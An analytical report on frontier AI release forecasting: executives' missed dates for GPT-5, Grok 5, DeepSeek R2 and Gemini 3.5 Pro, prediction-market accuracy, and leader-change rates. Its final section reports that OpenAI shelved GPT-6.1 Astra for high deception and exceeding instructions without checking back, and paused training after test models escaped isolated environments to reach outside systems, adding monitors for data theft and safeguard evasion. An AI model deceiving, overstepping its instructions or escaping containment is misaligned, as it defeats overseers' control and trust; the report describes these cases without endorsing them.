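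## Release dates forecast for GPT-5, Grok 5 and DeepSeek's R2

Meta never announced the dates it missed with Behemoth, so outsiders know them only from leaks. The heads of OpenAI and of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave their dates in public, and thousands of people recorded forecasts or placed bets on them, so their errors can be measured. One simple measure is the slip, which is the actual wait divided by the stated wait. If an executive promises a model in two months and it takes six, the slip is 3.

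### Stated dates and what followed

On February 12, 2025, someone asked Sam Altman when OpenAI would release GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. He answered "weeks / months", according to the text copied by Willison (2025). GPT-4.5 came out 15 days later and GPT-5 after 176 days, on August 7. Reporters had to guess how long he meant, and SiliconANGLE's headline, *OpenAI to launch GPT-5 in a matter of months, GPT-4.5 within weeks* (2025), repeated his two words. GPT-5 took 1.9 times as long as forecast if "months" meant three, but came out within a week of the forecast date if it meant six.

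In February, OpenAI planned to build its reasoning model o3 into GPT-5 and not sell it separately. On April 4, Altman announced a "change of plans" (Willison, 2025). OpenAI would release o3 and the smaller o4-mini on their own, and GPT-5 would follow "in a few months". GPT-5 came out 125 days after that announcement. Altman said OpenAI could make GPT-5 much better than it had first thought, but a company could give that reason for any delay. His other two reasons, reported in TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5 is on hold as OpenAI changes plans* (2025), were more informative. Combining everything smoothly had been harder than expected, and OpenAI wanted enough computing capacity to meet demand. Neither reason implies that a training run had failed.

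Musk was more specific about Grok 5. On the day OpenAI released GPT-5, he wrote that Grok 5 would be out "before the end of this year", in a post reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Grok 5 Leak Reveals an AI So Large* (2026). In November 2025 he told an investment conference that it would come in the first quarter of 2026. xAI said in January that the model was "currently in training", according to LatestLY's *Grok 5 Release in 2026* (2026), but the first quarter also passed without a release. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February. Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen*, a Swedish article from June, noted that investors were buying into the largest stock market listing in history while nobody outside the company knew when Grok 5 would appear.

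Meanwhile, xAI released models numbered below Grok 5. On May 25, 2026, Musk said that V9-Medium had finished training and would come out in two to three weeks (Basenor, *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks*, 2026). It seems to have become Grok 4.5, which Musk said would open to the public on July 9 (PYMNTS, *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model*, 2026). Grok 4.6 followed on August 12 and Grok 4.7 on September 21, going by the dates of SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) and Deutscher's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026).

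That August, CometAPI, a company that resells access to AI models, gave the latest target for Grok 5 as the end of 2026. On November 10, Musk said Grok 5 "should exceed Opus 5.5", Anthropic's current model for most work, within "2 or 3 months". That points to January or February 2027, so the 2026 target now looks doubtful. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) adds that Grok 4.8 was still unreleased. Musk said his engineers had rewritten much of the software for reinforcement learning and for running the models. Such a rewrite could delay a release even if the model itself were fine, but he was talking about Grok 4.8 and doesn't seem to have explained the delay to Grok 5.

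DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose reasoning model R1 drew worldwide attention in January 2025, announced no release date for its successor, R2. In February 2025 Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that the company had planned to release R2 in early May and now hoped to do so sooner. In May DeepSeek released an update to R1 instead. In August the Financial Times, also citing unnamed sources, reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train on Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's, and that it had not managed a successful training run on them, even with Huawei engineers in its office. DeepSeek then returned to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model, the paper reported. DeepSeek's next full generation, V4, appeared as a preview in April 2026 and in general release that August. If the Financial Times was right, the delay came from a hardware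 choice that American competitors never had to make, so it was weak evidence about progress elsewhere.

| Model | Statement or report | Date given | What happened | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 12, 2025 | "weeks" | Released after 15 days | About 1, if it meant two weeks |
| GPT-5 | February 12, 2025 | "months" | Released after 176 days | 1.9, if it meant three months |
| GPT-5 | April 4, 2025 | "a few months" | Released after 125 days | 1.4, if it meant three months |
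| Grok 5 | August 7, 2025 | End of 2025 | Unreleased after 460 days | Above 3.1 |
| Grok 5 | November 2025 | End of March 2026 | Unreleased after about a year | Above 2.6 |
| Grok 4.5 (V9-Medium) | May 25, 2026 | Two to three weeks | Public after 45 days | 2.1 to 3.2 |
| Grok 5 | August 2026 | End of 2026 | Unreleased on November 10 | Not yet known |
| R2 | February 2025 (leak) | Early May 2025 | No R2, but a V4 preview after about 14 months | About 6, if V4 counts |

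OpenAI had the smallest delays, but Altman's wording also allowed the widest range of dates. Musk gave dates that anyone could check, and each time xAI took at least twice as long as he said. Grok 5 is still unreleased, so the delays on its two missed forecasts are still growing.

A slip can't be calculated for a model that never comes out, such as Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google promised for June 2026 and then shelved. An average that leaves such models out will understate delays. The same delay also produces a larger slip when the promised wait is shorter. A model that is two weeks late has a slip of 2 if the company promised it in two weeks, but only 1.1 if the company promised it in five months.

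### How forecasts of GPT-5 moved

Several websites collect forecasts from outsiders, who can allow for an executive's optimism. On Metaculus, people enter probabilities and earn points for accuracy. Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, where traders buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 62 cents implies a probability of about 62 percent. Manifold works similarly but mostly uses play money.

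The earliest of these forecasts were about a year too early. At the end of 2023, Metaculus' *When will GPT5 be announced?* (2023) had a median date of August 25, 2024, and forecasters gave only a 25 percent chance that the announcement would come after February 10, 2025. Measured from the end of 2023, the actual wait was about 2.5 times as long as the median forecast. The forecasters had no product to promote, but their median was less accurate than Altman's later statements under almost any interpretation of those statements.

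Stored copies of Manifold's market pages *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model* and *When will GPT 5 be released?* show traders' later forecasts, from before GPT-4.5 came out and from the spring after it. Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* gives Polymarket prices from the week of GPT-5's release.

| Date of forecast | Forecast for GPT-5 (released August 7, 2025) | Source |
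|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2023 | Median August 25, 2024 | Metaculus |
| September 20, 2024 | 23% before January 2025, 62% before March 2025 | Manifold |
| April 11, 2025, or somewhat earlier | May most likely at 29%, August 10% | Manifold |
| July 12, 2025 | 24% before August, 75% before September | Manifold |
| Early August 2025 | 75% by August 10 | Digital Money Box |

The forecasts became accurate about four weeks before the release. In July traders gave August a 51 percent chance (75 minus 24), up from 10 percent in the April copy. By then they could draw on Altman's comments about GPT-5 on a podcast and on leaks published in the press. Some people suspected that large purchases from new Polymarket accounts came from insiders. If so, the price in the last week partly reflected someone's knowledge of the schedule, which is useful to a reader but is weak evidence of how well outsiders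 can predict a release.

Even in July the forecasts were somewhat noisy. Manifold's *GPT-5 launches before July 31, 2025?* (2025) stood at 19 percent, a day after the other Manifold market stood at 24 percent for nearly the same event. A July contract on Polymarket attracted far more money, about $2 million from 2,508 traders, according to Struct, which tracks such markets.

Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) drew 1,229 forecasters. Their last median forecast was close: August 14, a week after the actual announcement. But they gave a 50 percent chance to dates between July 30 and September 12, and still gave a 25 percent chance to dates before July 30. Anyone who updated in August would have known that those earlier dates had passed, so many forecasters had probably left old predictions in place.

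### Scoring the forecasts

Metaculus averages its scores over the time a question is open, so a good last-minute forecast can't make up for two years of bad ones. Its baseline score compares a forecast with one that spreads probability about evenly over the allowed dates, and a score of zero means the two did equally well. The community did only slightly better than the even spread on the announcement question, where it scored 7.0, and on Metaculus' *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024), where it scored 11.6. It did slightly worse than the even spread on the question that closed in 2023, with a score of −3.1.

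The community's peer scores, which compare its forecasts with those of individual forecasters, were much higher, at 59.2, 47.0 and 14.7. Combining many people's forecasts helped a good deal, even though the combined forecast gave little information about the date for most of that time.

For a yes-or-no question, the usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a completely wrong one, and always forecasting 50 percent scores 0.25. Manifold's 62 percent forecast of a release before March 2025, which didn't happen, scores 0.62², or 0.38, which is worse than always forecasting 50 percent.

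The six prices in the September 2024 copy average 0.11, and the six from July 2025 average 0.03. Neither average means much by itself. Easy options, such as a 2 percent chance of a release within days, improve the September figure, and all six prices depend on one event, so they are not independent tests.

Forecasts are well calibrated if events given an 80 percent chance happen about 80 percent of the time. Manifold reports that, across all topics on its site, its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. Its forecasts of AI release dates could still be poorly calibrated, and three or four well-known models are too few to tell.

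### Thin markets for Grok 5, and a model that came early

Traders did well on the June 30 deadline for Grok 5 and badly on the next one. Orrery's *Grok 5 released by June 30, 2026?* shows a Polymarket price of 9 percent in late April. ClearMarket's *Grok 5 released by December 31?* gives a June 3 price of 6 percent for the same deadline, which passed without a release. Traders had already seen two of Musk's release dates pass, and with four weeks left they could see that Grok 5 wasn't ready.

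On Kalshi, the same day's prices were 14 percent for a release before July and 83 percent for one before October, according to ClearMarket's *Will xAI release Grok 5 by December 31, 2025?* (2026). Traders therefore gave a 69 percent chance of a release between July and September, though Musk had not named a new date since November. Grok 5 did not come out in those months, and the 83 percent forecast has a Brier score of 0.69.

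Trades in the October contract had totaled only about $3,200 since it opened, so one enthusiastic buyer could have set that price. It is better read as the opinion of a few people than as the judgment of a market. Prices for the June deadline had also fallen within a few hours for no obvious reason, from 16 percent on Kalshi and 11 percent on Polymarket.

Forecasters also sometimes expect releases too late. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) includes a November 2025 forecast for GPT-6, with a median of March 9, 2027, and a 25 percent chance of a release before September 26, 2026. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026, about six months before the median. The slip, meaning the actual wait divided by the forecast wait, was roughly 0.6. Only 16 people had entered a forecast, and they may have been extrapolating from the long wait for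 GPT-5. Adding a year to every forecast would therefore not fix the mistakes of 2023.

### How a name decides the result

OpenAI had reportedly meant Orion to be GPT-5 but released it in late February 2025 as GPT-4.5, which Fortune (2025) interpreted as a sign of a smaller step. Because of the name change, a trader who knew in September 2024 exactly when Orion would be finished and released would still have lost money betting that GPT-5 would come out before March 2025.

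The Manifold market's rules tried to deal with this problem by covering "the model expected to be called GPT-5" under any name, as long as OpenAI made clear that it was the same model. OpenAI never did, and the market stayed open. If Orion had counted, the 62 percent forecast would have favored the correct outcome, with a Brier score of 0.14 instead of 0.38.

Even then, traders could have argued about it, because the rules required a price like that of ChatGPT Plus, which was $20 a month. For its first week, which ended in March, GPT-4.5 was available in ChatGPT only to people who paid $200 a month.

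Manifold's other market and the Polymarket contract avoided the dispute because their rules explicitly excluded GPT-4.5. Traders still found other gaps. One asked what would happen if OpenAI called its next model "GPT-Orion", another asked whether o1-preview counted, and a third asked about a "GPT-4z" that was no smarter than GPT-4.

A company can also make a release forecast come true by giving the expected name to another model. In May 2026 Basenor described V9-Medium as xAI's next flagship. If Musk had released it as Grok 5 instead of Grok 4.5, Kalshi's 83 percent would have been right, even though the model would have been the same. Polymarket's rules exclude Grok 4.5 by name but accept a model "recognized as a successor to Grok 4" if it is about as important a successor as Grok 3 was to Grok 2. They don't specify who has to recognize it. DeepSeek could also have released V4 or the May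 2025 update as R2.

The rules also differ on what counts as a release. Polymarket accepts an open waiting list, while Kalshi requires a public release outside a closed beta but allows access to require an expensive subscription. This difference will soon matter because Musk planned to introduce Grok 4.8 through a "soft rollout to Bot users", and it was unclear who those users were. A well-posed question about Grok 5 might read as follows:

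> Will xAI or its parent company SpaceX release a model named Grok 5 to the public by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on June 30, 2027? The answer is yes if, by then, any adult in the United States can start using the model through Grok's website, app or developer interface, free or at a published price, without an invitation or a wait for approval. The company must call the model "Grok 5" or "Grok 5.0". A reduced version such as "Grok 5 mini" does not count, and neither does a model with any other name, even if the company says it began as Grok 5. The company's release notes determine the release date. If they are missing or contradict each other, the answer is yes only if both Reuters and the Associated Press have reported such a release by July 7, 2027.

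The Grok 5 question depends strictly on the model's name, so it is easy to settle but doesn't measure the model's quality. Anyone tracking xAI's progress should also ask about a score, such as whether any xAI model will reach a stated value on a public index. That second question has to specify the day for checking the index, because old scores can change.

### How often a new model takes the lead

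Forecasting when the next record will be set is in some ways easier than forecasting when a named model will be released, because there are more past cases. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Epoch AI counted 17 changes of leader on the index between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

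The simplest forecast assumes a constant rate, meaning that a change is equally likely in any week, however long the current model has led. With a median of seven weeks, the chance of a change within t weeks is

P(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/7)

This gives 33 percent for four weeks and 72 percent for thirteen.

These figures are probably too low. If leaders were replaced at a constant rate, some would stay on top for a very long time, which would pull the average above the median. A median of seven weeks would mean an average of about ten, and 17 changes would take about 172 weeks. They took about 120, so the average stay was close to seven weeks too. Using that average instead gives 43 percent for four weeks and 84 percent for thirteen. If the rate were constant, both calculations would give roughly the same answer.

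The long stays don't fit a constant rate well either. With a median of seven weeks, about five of the 17 stays should have lasted more than thirteen weeks. Only one did, that of OpenAI's o1, at just over three months. GPT-4's year-long stay came before the count started. A constant rate based on the average stay instead of the median predicts about three, and chance could explain the difference between three and one. Seventeen stays are too few to be sure, but their lengths seem to have varied less than a constant rate would produce.

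That is plausible, since a company that has just lost the lead usually needs some weeks to respond. Suppose, for illustration, that each change of leader takes two steps, such as finishing a model and then releasing it, that each step happens at a constant rate, and that the two together take seven weeks on average. The chance of a new leader within four weeks is then 31 percent just after a change, but 55 percent once the current model has led for seven weeks. So a forecaster should first check how long ago the last change was.

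The count depends on how a change of leader is defined. Globaia, which uses the same index, counts only 12 changes because it leaves out cases where a company overtakes its own model. Epoch AI also refits all the scores together as new results arrive, and explains that the values "may shift slightly even for models whose data have not changed". When two models are close, a small shift could add or remove a change of leader. The pace may also have varied over the period, as The Decoder notes that changes have come faster, with smaller jumps, since reasoning models appeared in late 2024.

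These estimates don't apply to a particular named model. The 17 changes came from several companies, and any of them could have produced the next one. If one company accounted for three of the changes, it took the lead about once every 40 weeks, and its chance of doing so in the next thirteen weeks would be about 28 percent, compared with 84 percent for all companies combined. Even the 28 percent covers any model the company might release, whatever its name.

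*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) shows how misleading pooled numbers can be. It covers 67 flagship model releases from seven companies, whether or not the models set a record. The average gap between releases across the industry fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. Segreto calculates that at that rate, a new flagship would appear every day by 2029. But part of the change comes from more companies releasing models. In 2026 Anthropic released a model every 29 days on average and OpenAI every 35, compared with 116 and 103 days in 2024. That is still a large acceleration, but part of it came from a one-time shift to releasing smaller updates more often.

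His data contain some errors. He puts 29 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but the gap was closer to 33. He also says Meta had released no frontier model since Llama 4, which overlooks Muse Spark.

For a named model, the company's own record of meeting dates is a better guide than an industry-wide rate, even if the record is short, because it is evidence about that model and the people building it. Musk predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 in "2 or 3 months", a period that ends on about February 10, 2027. He missed all three of the earlier xAI dates whose outcome is known. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from very few cases, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. That makes one success in five, or a 20 percent chance that Grok 5 is out by then. If Grok 5 instead takes two to three times as long as Musk predicted, it will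 take four to nine months and be released between March and August 2027. Both estimates treat his remark as a release date, though he was predicting how good the model would be, and two of the three missed dates concern the same unfinished model.

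## Gemini 3.5 Pro, promised for June 2026 and shelved

Google gave a firmer date for Gemini 3.5 Pro than Musk gave for Grok 5, and then dropped the model. Gemini Pro models are larger and more capable than Flash models, which are faster and cheaper. On May 19, 2026, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash at I/O, its annual developer conference. The announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *Google Gemini Launch Delayed as Tech Falls Short of Internal Goals* (2026), said that Google was already using 3.5 Pro internally and added, "we look forward to rolling it out next month". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, also said the model would come in June.

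### From the promise to Gemini 4 Argon

Google did not release the model in June, and mid-July rumors that it would launch within 48 hours were wrong. On July 16, Bloomberg reported that the model was months behind schedule, mainly because its coding fell short of internal goals. The article cited ten current and former employees, and The Next Web's *Google’s next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule* gives the fullest account of it. The "months" are presumably counted from an internal schedule, or from I/O in May, when many people had expected the model, because Google's public date had passed only 16 days earlier.

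A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was "shipping quickly across a wide range of models" and testing 3.5 Pro with partners. In the parts of the reply that other outlets reproduced, the spokesperson did not dispute the delay or give a new date.

The following week Google released three more small models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google said 3.5 Pro was still in testing but its team was already working on the next generation, according to Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4*. Alphabet first mentioned Gemini 4 publicly on its July earnings call, when the model was in pretraining, according to Lundy's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*.

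On August 11, 凤凰网's Chinese-language article *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026) relayed a SemiAnalysis claim that Google might have shelved 3.5 Pro and might promote Gemini 4 early to fill the gap. Google's website still listed 3.5 Pro as "coming soon" in early September, when Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, asked where the flagship was. Google did not confirm the cancellation until September 30, three months after the promised date, when it announced Gemini 4 Argon. A spokesperson said Google no longer planned to release 3.5 Pro, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays*.

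Argon is larger than Google's Pro models. Google first offered it only to selected cybersecurity partners vetted through its Fairwind program, and set no date for a public release (Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*). On October 13 it opened Argon to paying developers and to subscribers, whose plans start at $20 a month in the United States (Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*). If Argon counts as the model Google promised in May, the public waited 147 days instead of at most 42, or 3.5 times the promised maximum. Google replaced Argon in the Gemini app 36 days later, on November 18, with a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon (Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026)).

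### The fall in Alphabet's shares

Alphabet's shares fell on the day of Bloomberg's report, but accounts differ on how much. Outlook Business gave nearly 3 percent, The Next Web more than 3 percent, and Business Today (2026) about 4 percent. A Yahoo Finance headline listed in Byoviral's *Google Gemini Launch Delayed as Tech Falls Short of Internal Goals* (2026) gave 5 percent. The outlets may have checked the price at different times. Another headline on the same list cited both the delay and a European Union order, so it isn't clear how much the delay contributed to the fall.

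Investors were evidently worried about more than the cost of a failed training run, and were probably asking whether Alphabet's spending would produce a model as good as OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, estimated that a training run for such a model can cost up to $400 million, according to *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model*, carried by Business Standard. Alphabet was on track to spend $190 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), so $400 million would be about 0.2 percent of its spending. A 3 percent fall in the value of a company worth trillions of dollars is far more than $400 million.

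A week later Alphabet reported that its cloud revenue had grown 82 percent, so the lack of a new flagship model had not yet obviously hurt that business.

### Reported causes

Google has confirmed that it missed the June 2026 date and will not release 3.5 Pro, but it has not publicly explained why. The table shows the causes that reporters' sources gave and how much of this Google has acknowledged.

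| Reported cause | Who reported it | What Google has said |
|---|---|---|
| Coding fell short of internal goals | Bloomberg | No confirmation, and it denied a similar report about Gemini 4 |
| New training data in late June gave disappointing results | Bloomberg, from one person | No confirmation |
| Teams competed for computing capacity | Bloomberg | Computing supply was constrained, but it didn't link this to the delay |
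| Many groups had a say in each release, and the model had to work in Search, Maps and YouTube | Bloomberg | No confirmation |
| Several divisions built competing AI coding tools | Bloomberg | It had brought most of its developer tools together on one platform, Antigravity |
| Candidates for 3.5 Pro improved too little on Flash | Wall Street Journal | No confirmation |
| Low morale and departures | Axios, from half a dozen current and former employees | It disputes that morale affected its models |

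The evidence that limited computing capacity held back 3.5 Pro is indirect. The Next Web describes engineers who ran into limits when trying to use AI for their own work, which doesn't show that 3.5 Pro was short of chips for training. More relevantly, Shao reports the Journal's sources as saying that changing a Flash model takes less computation than changing a Pro model, so several teams can try different ideas on Flash at once. Pro models would then improve more slowly than Flash models even if nothing went wrong.

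This fits the Journal's report that Google discarded candidates for 3.5 Pro because they weren't enough of an improvement over Flash. The Flash models were improving very fast on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering. InternetUA's *Google знову відклала Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026) reports that 3.5 Flash scored 37 percent in May and 3.6 Flash 49 percent in July. Gemini 3.8 Flash, released on September 2, passed about 74 percent of attempts on version 1.1 of the test. The scores may not be strictly comparable, because the version and settings may have changed. But a Pro model that looked worthwhile in June could have looked pointless by August, much as Claude 3.5 Opus may have had too small an advantage over Sonnet.

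### Whether Google restarted training

Business Today wrote that Google was "restarting its training process" after the new data failed to help. It presented this as part of a summary of Bloomberg's report. Byoviral, a news aggregator, went further and referred to "a full rebuild" of the model.

Bloomberg probably said neither. The summaries of its article by The Next Web, PYMNTS, Android Authority (*Google’s next flagship Gemini model reportedly stuck months behind schedule*, 2026) and Business Report (*Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro*) don't mention a restart. A restart would have been one of the most newsworthy details, so all four are unlikely to have left it out. The Next Web and Android Authority do say that Google updated its training data in late June and that the results were disappointing, which someone could easily have misread as a restart.

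The timing also suggests that engineers gave an existing model further training rather than starting again. Google had results from the new data within about three weeks, which would be very quick for pretraining a flagship model from scratch and then post-training it. The difference matters for forecasting because further training might delay a release by weeks, while starting again could take many months.

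### What outsiders could have concluded on three dates

After I/O, it would have been reasonable to put the chance of a June release at about 60 percent. Companies had kept only two of six comparable public promises: Anthropic's for Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's for GPT-4.5. Anthropic broke its promise for Claude 3.5 Opus, and xAI missed two dates for Grok 5 and one for Grok 4.5. With two successes in six, Laplace's rule gives a 38 percent chance that the next promise will be kept. That is probably too low for Google, since these cases are well known partly because they went wrong, and Google's date was only six weeks away.

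Traders were much more confident. A copy of Polymarket's *Next Google Gemini Pro Model released by...?* (2026) from about June 13 shows an 87 percent chance of a new Pro model by June 30 and 97 percent by July 31. No new Pro model came out by either date, which gives the forecasts Brier scores of 0.76 and 0.94. The prices also implied a 29 percent chance of a release in the last four days of June, up from 12 percent a few days earlier. As June went on without a release, traders seem to have moved their forecasts toward the end of the month rather than past it.

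They may have given too much weight to Google's statement that employees were already using the model. A company needs people to use a model to find its flaws, so a model that will disappoint is about as likely to be used internally as one that won't.

By July 15, the most informative fact was that Google had missed its June date without setting a new one. Suppose a forecaster had started with a 25 percent chance that the model had serious problems, and had given a sound model a 75 percent chance of release by July 15 and a troubled one a 5 percent chance. Of 100 such models, about 24 troubled ones and 19 sound ones would still be unreleased, so the chance of serious problems would have risen to 56 percent. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would also raise the chance of serious problems.

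Other signs of a launch that month were weak evidence. According to 凤凰网, a user posted a screenshot of 3.5 Pro on Arena, a public site for comparing models, and said it had disappeared after 30 minutes. If the screenshot was real, it showed only that Google had a version worth testing, which the company had already said. On July 3, the odds of a new Gemini flagship by the end of the month had jumped to 84 percent on a prediction market tracked by Orrery. But other models also counted under the market's rules, including a general release of the older Gemini 3.1, so the odds were a poor guide to whether 3.5 Pro would launch. The rumor of a launch within 48 hours was even weaker evidence without a named source or a record of earlier correct claims.

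On July 17, a forecaster who had read Bloomberg's report should have considered a July release unlikely and cancellation a real possibility, although Bloomberg had reported only a delay. The report drew on ten people and gave a specific cause for a missed date that anyone could verify. Google's reply that it was testing the model with partners should have changed the forecast little, because that could be true whether the launch was a week away or in doubt. Of the four earlier models that reportedly disappointed their own companies, OpenAI released Orion and Meta released Avocado, but Claude 3.5 Opus and Behemoth apparently never came out. Four cases can't support a precise estimate, but they suggest that cancellation was about as likely as release.

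The dozens of follow-up articles added almost no evidence, since they repeated one report. The fall in the share price was not separate evidence either, because investors were reacting to the same news. There was also little reason to expect slower progress at other companies, since Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and Meta had just released models that were further ahead of Google's in coding.

### How far behind Google fell

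In Google's own comparison, published with Argon, the model had the best score on 12 of 18 benchmarks and tied for first on another, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*. It did especially well on office work, scoring 65.4 percent on a test of financial tasks where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.5 percent. Its results were still uneven on coding, the reported weakness of 3.5 Pro. Argon trailed on two of the four coding benchmarks Google chose, and Astra beat it by 10.5 percentage points on FrontierSWE v2. On DeepSWE v1.1, Argon scored 77.9 percent, only about 4 points more than the much cheaper 3.8 Flash.

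As Google prepared to launch Gemini 4, Bloomberg's sources said the model did better on benchmarks than in employees' daily work, particularly in some kinds of coding. Google called that inaccurate, and another employee said there was "large consensus" inside the company that the model had reached the frontier. Outside measurements are a better guide than either side's claims. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score, shows how Google's position changed. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers* gives the index scores after Google released Carbon, a still more capable model, on November 10.

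| Date in 2026 | Google's position on the index | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 11 | Eighth among companies | 凤凰网 |
| September 3 | Best model, 3.8 Flash, in tenth place | Shao |
| October 13 | Argon level with GPT-6 Astra | Engadget |
| November 10 | Carbon first with 59, Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, Astra at 57 | Hindustan Times |
| November 18 | Neon third with 61, Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 | Jagran Josh |

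Google released Argon to the public about six weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra, so by this measure it was that far behind OpenAI in mid-October. Google took first place in November, but its one-point lead was too small to mean much, since scores can shift by that amount. Carbon's score was 60 eight days later. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on the same day as Carbon, and Fable was soon four points ahead of Google's best model.

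Argon also cost only 60 percent as much per task as Astra, but that was at introductory prices, which Google planned to double after November 30. If customers used it in the same way, it would then cost about 20 percent more than Astra.

Google took longer to catch up in coding. Neon ranked first on Artificial Analysis's separate index of coding agents when it came out on November 18, four months after Bloomberg reported that coding was delaying 3.5 Pro. Even during the delay, how Google compared with its rivals depended on the test and on what a customer would pay. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on DeepSWE v1.1 at an average of $2.36 per task, compared with $11.84 for Opus.

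Google had no new flagship on general sale for three and a half months after the promised date, but the delay probably wasn't what put it behind OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Journal's sources, the versions of 3.5 Pro that Google discarded were little better than Flash. If they were right, releasing one of those versions in June would not have closed the gap.

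## Models and training runs held back for safety in 2026

OpenAI cancelled the release of its flagship model GPT-6.1 Astra and gave safety as the reason. It had planned to release the model, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on September 28 and OpenAI confirmed it the same day, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The cancellation came two days before Google confirmed that it had shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, amid reports that the model wasn't good enough.

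Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what someone had asked it to do without checking back. Such faults matter more as people give models longer tasks. In a hypothetical case where a model oversteps its instructions in 1 percent of its decisions, each independent of the others, the chance of at least one overstep is about 10 percent on a task with ten decisions and 63 percent on a task with a hundred. Such a model would be a poor product as well as a dangerous one, so it is hard to separate a safety failure from a performance failure here.

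Ray also quotes OpenAI's description of Astra as "state-of-the-art" in software engineering and several other fields. That description seems to be of GPT-6 Astra, so it isn't evidence of how well 6.1 scored.

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out with GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by November 18, 51 days after the cancellation, and scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. In *AI #197*, the newsletter writer thezvi thought it was more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and kept using mostly Claude Opus 5.5.

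It is unclear from the new number whether 6.2 is 6.1 with more training to fix its faults or a different model. Seven weeks is long enough for another round of post-training, since Reflection spent only four weeks on reinforcement learning for Beam. It is probably too short to pretrain and post-train a flagship model from scratch, though OpenAI may have started work on 6.2 earlier.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

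OpenAI also paused training twice that summer and autumn, after models it was testing or training got out of their isolated environments and reached outside computer systems. On August 18, it described the first slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

Right after the July incident, the company stopped inference (running a model rather than training it) for its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The post gives no dates for this pause but describes it as over, so it must have begun by August 4. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18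 and, according to the company's September post *Path to Astra*, stayed on hold until August 28.

Smaller-scale training continued during the two-week pause reported in headlines, as Fortune (2026) noted, and OpenAI's post mentions no pause in pretraining. But some work stopped for longer than two weeks. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra might have "Critical" cybersecurity abilities under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. It then required its strictest security for all work involving Astra, and a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to the more secure systems on August 18.

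OpenAI wrote that the new security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of that burden will continue after the pauses, because automated systems now monitor the company's most capable models for signs of unauthorized access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates that this takes about 20 percent as much computation as the inference being monitored. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference, since every attempt at a task requires it. If a ten-week run consisted entirely of inference and OpenAI had no spare chips, monitoring would extend it to twelve weeks, a delay as long as the August pause.

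The September pause was shorter but covered more. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed both reinforcement learning and internal inference of its frontier models on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on September 20. OpenAI did not announce the resumption until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A forecaster who assumed in mid-October that training was still paused would have been about two weeks out of date.

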